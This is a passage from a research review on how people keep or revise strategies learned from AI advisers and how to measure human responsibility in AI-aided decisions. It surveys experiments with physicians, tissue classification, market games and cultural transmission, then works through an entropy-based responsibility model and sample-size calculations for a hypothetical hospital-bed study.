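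Strategy retention takes three forms. The doctor may keep using the machine's survival estimates even though her patients' results suggest that they are wrong (retention after contrary feedback). She may keep ranking patients by their chance of survival after the hospital switches the machine off (retention after the advice stops). New colleagues who have never used the machine may learn the rule from her (transmission). Evidence of one form is not evidence of another, since she might follow the machine for years despite poor results and then drop its rule as soon as it stops working.

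### Working out which rule someone uses

Researchers have to infer a person's rule from their choices, and only choices on which the possible rules disagree help. Suppose a ward has one free bed, and a doctor must choose between patient A and patient B in each of three pairs. The table shows which patient the doctor would choose under each of three rules.

| Pair | Best chance of survival | First to arrive | Youngest |
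|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | B | B |

A doctor who chooses A every time is probably ranking by survival. But if she slips once and chooses A, A and B, her choices match each rule in two cases, and the researcher can't tell which rule she is using. Adding more cases solves this because one slip then matters less. With twelve pairs, four of each type, a doctor who ranks by survival and slips one time in ten would match that rule in about 11 cases and each of the other rules in 4 or 5.

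As with overrides, the researcher needs some of the doctor's choices from before she saw any advice. If the doctor later adopts the machine's rule, a few exceptions don't mean she has dropped it. She may be keeping a bed free, as participants in the Dutch ward simulation may have done when they broke the guidelines.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, inferred people's strategies in three ways. Participants made ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400. Nobody could score more than 2,000 without this strategy, so the researchers could identify who was using it from scores above that limit. They also counted how many of each person's moves matched what the machine would have done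 from the same position, and asked people to describe their strategy in writing.

A written description can miss people who use a rule but can't explain it, and can include people who state a rule but don't apply it. On the ward, no score could identify the rule as clearly as 2,000 points did, so the researcher would have to rely on matching choices and written explanations.

### Dropout rates and comparison groups

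Suppose 100 doctors adopt the machine's rule, and 80 still use it after the first round of patients, 72 after the second and 68 after the third. The dropout rate for a round is the number of doctors who abandon the rule during that round divided by the number who were using it when the round began. The rates are 20% (20 of 100), 10% (8 of 80) and 5.6% (4 of 72).

The doctors may be growing more attached to the rule, but the same pattern can arise when nobody's attachment changes. Suppose a third of the doctors have a 60% chance of dropping the rule in each round and the rest never drop it. On average, 80, 72 and 69 doctors would still be using it after the three rounds, almost the same as in the example. The dropout rate falls because the doctors most likely to drop the rule do so first. Asking the doctors at the start how much they believe in the rule would help the researcher tell the two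 explanations apart.

The 68 remaining doctors may also be keeping the rule out of habit, not deference to the machine. To find out, the researcher needs a comparison group that began with the same rule but was told it came from an experienced colleague. If 67 of 100 doctors in that group still use the rule, the machine has made no real difference. If only 50 do, deference to the machine could plausibly explain the gap. The researcher has to assign the source at random, because doctors who choose to adopt a machine's rule probably already trust machines more.

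Another group of doctors could start with their own rules. This would show how long doctors keep a rule nobody suggested to them, but the comparison would be harder to interpret because their rules may work better or worse than the machine's, and they may be more committed to rules they chose themselves.

### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians keep an AI's strategy after feedback contradicts it, using two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Doses were unlimited, so the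 physicians did not have to allocate a scarce resource.

The classification was wrong in both experiments, because the label did not affect a patient's chance of recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

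| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the high-sensitivity label, and after seeing all 60 results they still thought the drug worked better for those patients.

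In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped hide the AI's error. They treated about 27 of the 30 high-sensitivity patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered, so the AI would have appeared right. A physician could discover the error only by comparing recovery between the two groups among patients who received the drug.

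That can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the physician did. Physicians may have noticed recoveries after treatment, about 8 in the low-sensitivity group and 16 in the other, without asking how many patients recovered untreated. They left about 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated, of whom about 13 would have recovered. Yet they rated the useless drug as moderately effective for that group.

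Some trust in the labels was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and acknowledge that physicians probably assumed someone had. One session was also fairly weak evidence against a validated system. If chance determined each recovery in the first experiment, the recovery rates of the two treated groups would have differed by at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time, even though the labels meant nothing.

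The experiments had no group whose labels came from a person, so they can't show that physicians were deferring to AI in particular. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern among lay people without describing the classification as AI-based. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels any more closely than other physicians did. People may find it hard to unlearn a label, whatever its source.

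Dropout rates also can't be calculated from the treatment rates, which are averages over all the patients with a given label. A physician who followed the labels for 30 patients and then ignored them could have the same average as one who partly followed them throughout. Reporting treatment rates for each successive group of ten patients would distinguish the two.

### Errors that outlast the AI

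In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) studied what happens after the advice stops, using a task that didn't involve scarcity. Participants judged whether tissue samples were diseased from images of their dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light counted as diseased, and for the rest the colours were reversed. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on every type of sample except one, in which the correct colour had only a 60% to 40% majority and the advice was always wrong.

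In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's advice misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those who never had it. After the researchers removed the AI, the rates were 18% and 5%, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. In another experiment, with 197 people, nearly all of the effect remained. The group that started with the AI misclassified 37% of these samples with its help and 33% without it, while the group that started alone misclassified 7% before getting the AI.

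The participants may have learned the AI's rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. To test whether the error would spread, Vicente and Matute added five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never given advice. People who had used the AI classified more of these samples in the direction of its error than people who had not. The averages were 2.91 and 2.15 out of five in the first of these experiments, and 3.72 and 2.65 in the second.

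This suggests that people had learned something more general from the AI than individual answers, but it may not have been a rule about tissue. Because of its error, the AI gave one of the two diagnoses for 40 of the 60 samples in the first of these experiments. Participants may have come to expect that diagnosis and chosen it whenever they were unsure. Using an AI that erred equally often in both directions would rule out this explanation.

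Noticing the AI's mistakes did not fully protect people from them. In the experiment with 197 people, about 81% said they had detected errors in its advice. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether a warning would help. Students who read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples with its advice and 7% after the advice was removed. Students who read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% with the advice and 19% afterward. The difference between the groups after the advice was removed was not statistically significant, although a more general warning reduced the carry-over in a later experiment. Even with a warning, people who had used the AI made more errors than people who never had.

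### When following the advice costs money

In the tissue experiments, people could follow bad advice without losing anything. *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) used two games in which advice affected what people earned. Participants competed for profit but didn't allocate a scarce resource.

In the pricing game, 107 people played sellers for ten rounds. Three sellers at a time set prices between 10 and 100. The seller with the lowest price earned that price as profit, and the other two earned nothing. Since each seller has a reason to undercut the others, economic theory predicts that prices will fall to 10. Some sellers received an algorithm's recommendations, which averaged 55, far too high.

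Sellers with personal recommendations initially set prices about 7 points higher than sellers without advice, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. They then cut their prices by more than 2 points a round and ended well below the sellers without advice, whose prices averaged around 33 throughout. Judging by average prices, the sellers with recommendations had stopped following them.

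But these sellers charged more than the algorithm recommended only 3.61% of the time. The expected figure if they had ignored the advice was 10.76%, which the researchers calculated by shuffling the recommendations between rounds. Rebholz and colleagues conclude that the advice still worked as a soft upper limit. Such a limit might also explain why prices ended lower than in the group without advice, where a few people kept the average up by setting very high prices. However, the 3.61% covers all ten rounds, including the early ones, when sellers were still following the advice. Those rounds may account for some of the gap, so the figure doesn't prove that the limit lasted to the end.

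In the quantity game, 129 people in groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, and the market price fell as total production rose. Theory predicts that each person will produce 24.75 units, although all three would earn more if each produced 16.5. One version of the algorithm gave biased advice, recommending 8.25 units less than the most profitable response to the competitors' previous choices. By the last round, the fitted trends put production at about 21 units with biased advice, 25 with unbiased personal advice and 28 with no advice. The groups with biased advice earned the most.

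The results probably differed because high prices lost sales to cheaper sellers, while low production benefited the whole group. But the algorithm kept giving advice until the end of both games, so neither game tested whether people would keep its strategy on their own. Switching off the advice for the last few rounds would have tested that.

### Passing a strategy on

An early experiment on transmission found that an algorithm's influence soon disappeared. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) recruited 177 people to fill places in 1,600 chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's route through a small network, then had 15 seconds to enter their own. Players earned points based on their routes, and the task involved no scarce resource. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm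 designed to accept the large early losses that people tend to avoid.

In networks where avoiding such losses was a mistake, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person at the same place in an all-human chain. The next person gained about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later players gained nothing. People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human player with the same score. They didn't know whether they were watching a human or an algorithm, so they can't have been reacting to that difference. They also copied fewer moves from human players whose routes included large losses, which suggests they disliked the losses themselves.

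Each chain used a single network, so players could copy a route without learning a rule. To test whether they had learned one, Brinkmann and colleagues fitted a choice model to estimate how readily people stop considering a route once it involves a large loss. People directly after the algorithm dropped such routes less readily than people in all-human chains, but people further along the chain did not differ from those in all-human chains.

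The 2025 network experiment, run by some of the same researchers and again without scarcity, had a different result. It involved 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned to accept early losses. Every network was new to the player, so players could not succeed just by copying a route.

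The machines' strategy appeared in every later generation in 9 of the 15 populations that had included machines. In the other six, it reached the generation after the machines but did not last. Of the 600 people in all-human populations, one discovered the strategy and four others learned it from that person. Brinkmann and colleagues classified populations by their best players, however, so most people in the nine populations may not have kept the strategy. In each generation after the machines, only about 30% to 50% of players described it in writing.

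Better opportunities to learn probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. In the later one, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Of those who could choose a machine, 90% did. Participants then watched and repeated the chosen player's moves on four networks, tried each network themselves and saw how they had done. In a computer simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random, which suggests that seeing who was successful mattered. A machine's strategy lasts only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and can clearly see its advantage, according to *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the experiment's publication in Nature Communications.

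Only one person in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and that was one generation before the end. The results therefore don't show whether people would keep a human's discovery for as long as a machine's. Researchers could make a better comparison by teaching the strategy to a few people in the first generation of some populations.

### Using the adviser again

People can also stop using a machine but keep its rule, or keep using a machine whose rule they don't understand. Willingness to use an adviser again therefore doesn't measure whether people keep its strategy. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people about their willingness to use an adviser again after three hypothetical decisions, on airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment, none of which involved scarcity. Each story ended badly because the person had either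 followed wrong advice or rejected advice that would have worked out better.

Participants were much more willing to use the adviser again after rejecting good advice than after following bad advice. This is unsurprising, because only the bad advice gave them a reason to doubt the adviser. Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out that the design can't separate the effect of following advice from the effect of the advice being wrong. The malpractice experiments had the same problem. Overall, participants were more willing to use a human expert again than an AI. The researchers had also predicted that bad advice would put participants off the AI more than the expert, but they found no significant difference.

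The study also measured regret and disappointment, but participants' answers to the questions about each emotion were inconsistent, with reliability scores between 0.26 and 0.51 (researchers usually want at least 0.7). The study therefore offers little evidence on whether regret makes people abandon an adviser. The researchers also excluded 154 of the 366 participants, and many of those excluded may have differed from those who remained.

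### When people revise, and what scarcity could change

People seem to revise a strategy when feedback makes it obvious that the strategy is working badly. A seller who followed the pricing advice could see immediately that a cheaper competitor had won. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study also received immediate feedback, but to use it they had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug for two types of patients, probably from memory. Giving them a summary table after every ten patients would show whether they were unwilling to revise their strategy or had only lost track of the results.

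The evidence on incentives is weaker. Participants in the market games and both network experiments earned more for doing well, but none of these experiments varied the size of the reward, so they can't show whether money made people revise sooner. Prior habits matter, since people in the 2022 chains were slow to copy a strategy of taking losses even when it led to better results. The later network experiment suggests that people can overcome such a habit if they can see the advantage and get enough practice.

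Moral rules are harder to revise through feedback. If patients die after the machine predicted they would survive, the doctor learns that its predictions are poor, but not whether survival is the right basis for allocating beds. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people responded to moral dilemmas, though without real consequences. An AI that explained its answers swayed participants about as much as a human majority did. But participants heard the AI's answer before giving each of their own, so the experiment measured immediate agreement rather than retention.

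None of these experiments tested whether scarcity changes how long people keep a machine's strategy. A shortage could prolong the use of a bad strategy by limiting what people can learn. Suppose each physician in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues had only 30 doses for 60 patients. A physician who trusted the AI's labels would give all 30 to the high-sensitivity patients and never see the drug work on anyone else. About 21 of the treated patients would recover, compared with 6 of the others, so the physician would have no evidence that the AI was wrong.

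Physicians with scarce doses might keep the AI's rule longer than physicians with plenty, even if they trust it no more. To rule this out, the researcher could show both groups the same results from another hospital, including results for some low-sensitivity patients who had received the drug.

When a ward has a bed for every patient, all the rules lead to the same choices, so the researcher can't tell which doctors are still using the machine's rule. One solution is to have half of the doctors work with the machine when beds are scarce and the other half when beds are plentiful, then switch the machine off and give every doctor the same twenty patients and four beds.

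## Checking whether the indicators measure responsibility

Suppose that when beds are scarce, doctors on the invented ward override the machine more often, drop its strategy sooner and receive less blame. Their responsibility may not have changed, because each of these measures can change for other reasons. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The Dutch ward simulation's score for personal values apparently lacked construct validity.

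### Rival explanations

A doctor who takes responsibility seriously should correct more of the machine's errors without overturning more of its right choices, and she should keep a rule only if it is good. She won't necessarily override more often, because the overrides and retention we should expect from her depend on whether the machine is right.

| Indicator | If it tracks responsibility | What else could move it | Comparison that would separate them |
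|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Rises with the doctor's control and knowledge | The patient's death | The same decision with a good and a bad outcome |
| Overrides | More errors corrected, no more right choices spoiled | Distrust of machines | The same advice from a machine or a colleague |
| Overrides | As above | Skill | The doctor's accuracy on similar patients without advice |
| Overrides | As above | Fear of blame | A review of overrides only, or of all decisions |
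| Overrides | As above | Effort | Overriding by one click or by filling in a form |
| Strategy retention | Good rules kept, bad rules dropped | Habit | The same rule after little or much practice |

These comparisons can rule out a rival explanation, but they don't establish that responsibility is the right one. To establish that, the researcher has to change responsibility itself, for example by telling some doctors that their choice is final and others that a senior doctor will see their choice and then make the decision. Telling doctors that their choices will be reviewed is not a good substitute, because it changes accountability, which *Check the box!* defines as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, as distinct from responsibility for the task.

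Researchers can also check whether two measures agree. In the Vienna triage study, physicians' ratings of the software's influence correlated at 0.81 with their weight of advice, but both measure influence. Measures of different things may diverge. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, observers held people slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice but didn't punish them more.

### The human's share of the outcome

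An override rate doesn't show how much the final allocation depends on the doctor. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes an entropy-based measure to estimate this. The measure covers only causal responsibility, meaning the person's contribution to what happens.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is always the same has an entropy of 0. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is:

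H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The human's share is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's part, Y, divided by the total uncertainty:

human's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help us predict the outcome at all.

On the ward, 4 of 20 patients get beds, so each patient's chance is 0.2 and the total uncertainty about each patient is 0.72 bits. If the doctor makes one swap in every round, three of the four recommended patients get beds, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each of the four. One of the other sixteen gets a bed, which leaves 0.34 bits about each of the sixteen. The average over all twenty patients is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.43 bits, and the doctor's share is 0.43 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.60.

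She changed only one bed in four, so a share of 60% doesn't mean that she decided who got 60% of the beds. The share is higher because even a few exceptions make the machine's list a much poorer guide to who gets a bed. It also doesn't rise steadily with the number of swaps. It is 0.88 for two swaps and almost 1 for three, but it falls to 0.90 for four. If she always rejects the whole list, the list again helps us predict the outcome, because we know that the four patients on it won't get a bed.

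The share measures influence but not care or merit. A doctor who picked one swap at random in each round would also score 0.60. Anna and Ben, the two invented reviewers who each made ten swaps in ten rounds, would get the same score, although Anna reduced the machine's errors and Ben added to them.

A thoughtful doctor can even score lower than one who chooses at random. The full version of the formula takes into account all the machine's information, including its ranking of the patients. If a doctor always takes the bed recommended for the machine's fourth choice and gives it to the fifth, anyone with the ranking can predict the result, so her share is 0.

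The measure is also awkward for studying scarcity. With ten beds instead of four, the doctor's share falls to 0.47 even though she still makes one swap per round. With twenty beds, who gets one is certain, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the pattern is stable over time. If the doctor made two swaps in each of the first five rounds and none in the last five, the pooled figure would still be 0.60, which describes neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result stabilizes.

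### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and felt in two experiments with 90 students. Neither experiment involved scarcity. Students played quality inspectors who judged from a rectangle's length whether a factory item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed an automated system's verdict. Each student judged 100 items with each of two systems, and only the last 50 counted, to allow for learning.

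The calculated share assumes that people combine their own judgement and the system's verdict perfectly, while the observed share comes from their actual choices. (To calculate a share, it is safest to use the formula in the 2018 paper, because the 2019 paper subtracts the wrong entropy in one step.)

| Student's own accuracy | System | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
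|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, but set to give many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the correlation is 0.98 between calculated and observed shares, and 0.94 between observed shares and felt responsibility. These figures make the model look more accurate than it is. Correlation ignores differences in level, so it stays high even though students with low accuracy had about three to four times as much influence as the model calculated when they used the accurate system. A correlation between six group averages also can't show whether individuals who felt more responsible had contributed more.

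Douer and Meyer checked whether the students' excess influence came from using their own information poorly or from giving the system too little weight. On the study's accuracy scale, the better system scored 2.3 alone, but less accurate students working with it scored only 2.0, so they would have done better by always following its signal. These students demanded stronger evidence of a defect when the signal was green than when it was red, but the difference was only about half the ideal size. They were therefore giving the system too little weight, and their excess influence made the results worse.

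Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. However, students in the second experiment rated the accurate system's ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1, so they knew it was better. They may have underestimated how much better, or felt they ought to contribute something. A researcher could test the second possibility by telling some students that following the system every time is acceptable.

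A more basic problem is that none of the three questions used to score felt responsibility was about duty, fault or responsibility. They covered whether students had used the system's signals, relied on them more than on their own judgement, and could have done as well without them. The 0.94 correlation therefore suggests only that students had a fair idea of how much they relied on the system.

Students' opinions of the system also explained more of their felt responsibility than their observed share did. This matters for any study that compares overrides with felt responsibility, because a doctor who thinks the machine is poor will probably override it more and also feel that more of the outcome depends on her. The two would then rise together even if neither measures moral responsibility.

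Students also answered a separate question about whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process." Less accurate students using the accurate system gave this an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer conclude that students judged other people much as they judged themselves, but they normalised the scores first, which hides differences in overall level. The two questions also measure different things, because someone can contribute little to a decision and still be responsible for it.

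A later experiment allows a fairer comparison, because decision-makers and observers answered the same questions. In Douer and Meyer (2020), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 30 students did the inspection task while 30 others sat behind them and watched. The students doing the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one, and the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Both groups gave lower ratings with the accurate system, but the difference was only about half as large for observers. Observers may therefore underestimate how much a doctor's contribution changes when the machine improves, even if they watch every decision.

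### An operator with no influence

A person with no calculated influence can still get all the blame. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory, where nothing was scarce. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About one signal in 3,900 is false, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. To check, the operator has to climb a ladder, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the signal was right. Even when an operator believes that the tank still contains milk, the signal is right 99.8% of the time, so the cheapest policy is always to flush. An operator who follows this policy has a calculated influence of zero.

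Five employees then judged an invented case in which an operator obeyed a false signal and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One of them, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the case had little responsibility for the loss. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held the operator fully responsible. Douer and colleagues treat the ratings as anecdotal.

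The supervisor in the story had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor objected that the operator could have called to ask, an option the calculation left out. But by the factory's figures, the tanks send about 144 signals a day, and calling about each one would rarely be worth the trouble. The judges knew that this signal was false, but to the operator in the story it looked like all the others.

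In another story, the operator suspected a false signal, climbed up to check and found it was correct. Most of the judges thought the operator was right to check, but three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. A low override rate in that control room could therefore reflect the effort of climbing up to check, or fear of being blamed for a delay, as much as trust in the sensors.

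The model's share is an average over many decisions, while managers and courts usually judge a single decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds a measure of how reasonable a single choice was, given what the person knew. The best available action scores 1, and a worse one scores less. In the paper's example, a person dismisses a warning because their own evidence points strongly to a false alarm. Combined with the warning, that evidence gives an 8% chance that the warning is right. Dismissing it scores 1, even though the warning turns out to be right.

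This comes closer to measuring merit, but the score depends on the units used for the payoffs. In another of their cases, the second-best action scores 0.78. Doubling all the payoffs would lower this to about 0.6, even though the choice is the same. On the ward, someone would also have to assign a numerical value to each death.

### One study with all three indicators

A study to test the indicators needs doctors to be able to override the machine's recommendations under both scarce and ample supply. For example, each case could involve two patients and one intensive-care bed, with the machine recommending who gets it. Under scarcity, the patient the doctor doesn't choose gets no intensive care. With ample supply, that patient gets an equally good bed at a hospital twenty minutes away, so the choice still matters a little. The researcher randomly assigns each doctor to one condition, then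 tells half of each group that their choice is final and the other half that a senior doctor will see their choice and decide.

1. Each doctor rates her trust in such machines, then chooses between the patients in twelve pairs without advice. This shows how accurate she is and which rule she already uses.
2. She makes 20 decisions with the machine's advice, which an expert panel has judged wrong in six cases. The researcher counts correct and mistaken overrides separately.
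3. After every fifth decision, before learning what happened to the patients, she rates how responsible she feels and how much she worries about criticism.
4. The researcher switches the machine off and gives every doctor the same twelve new pairs under scarcity, to see who still uses its rule. All the doctors then see the same evidence from another hospital that the rule works badly, and choose in twelve more pairs.
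5. Observers read a sample of the decisions, and in every case the patient who did not get the bed has died. They rate the blame of the doctor, the machine and the hospital separately.

The rating in step 3 should ask only about the doctor. In the first experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, the slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", so participants could have read it as a rating of their own responsibility instead of a way to divide responsibility between teammates.

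If overrides reflect responsibility, doctors with the final say should correct more of the machine's errors without overriding more of its correct choices. If both kinds of override increase equally, these doctors may just be asserting themselves. They should also be quicker to drop the rule once they see it works badly, and observers who know who had the final say should blame these doctors more. If supply affects the indicators but having the final say does not, the researcher shouldn't attribute the effect of scarcity to responsibility. Going without a bed is worse than being transferred, so higher stakes could explain the effect.

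The analysis also has to link each doctor's ratings to her behaviour. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, did this with 24 people in a driving simulator, a task that involved no scarce resources. Drivers rated their control and responsibility after each of eight drives with an automated system. The statistical model gave each driver their own baseline. The researchers expected drivers who reacted more slowly to the system's failures to feel less in control, but found the opposite, so even a plausible link needs testing. For the ward, the model should also include each doctor's average rating, to separate whether a doctor overrides more when she feels more responsible than usual from whether doctors who generally feel more responsible override more.

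### How many doctors the study needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference between override rates of 20% and 30% per bed. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

This number assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same doctor are correlated because some doctors override far more than others. If that correlation is 0.2 and each doctor makes 20 decisions, the researcher has to multiply the number by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8. Each of the two supply conditions then needs about 1,390 decisions, or 70 doctors, for a total of 140 doctors.

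Asking each doctor for more decisions helps very little. With 40 decisions each, the study would need 64 doctors per group, and no number of decisions would bring this below 58. The correlation matters more, because a value of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would require about 125 doctors per group. The researcher should therefore estimate it in a pilot study first.

The same 140 doctors are enough to test the effect of having the final say, if it also changes the override rate from 20% to 30%. Correct overrides are harder to study because each doctor sees only six wrong recommendations. Under the same assumptions, a study with 70 doctors per group could detect a rise in the correct override rate from 50% to about 63%, but not a much smaller rise.

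A study would need about 560 doctors, four times as many, to detect whether the effect of having the final say is 10 points larger under scarcity. If scarcity raised overrides only from 20% to 25%, which may be more realistic because most scarcity effects have been small, each supply condition would need about 260 doctors instead of 70.
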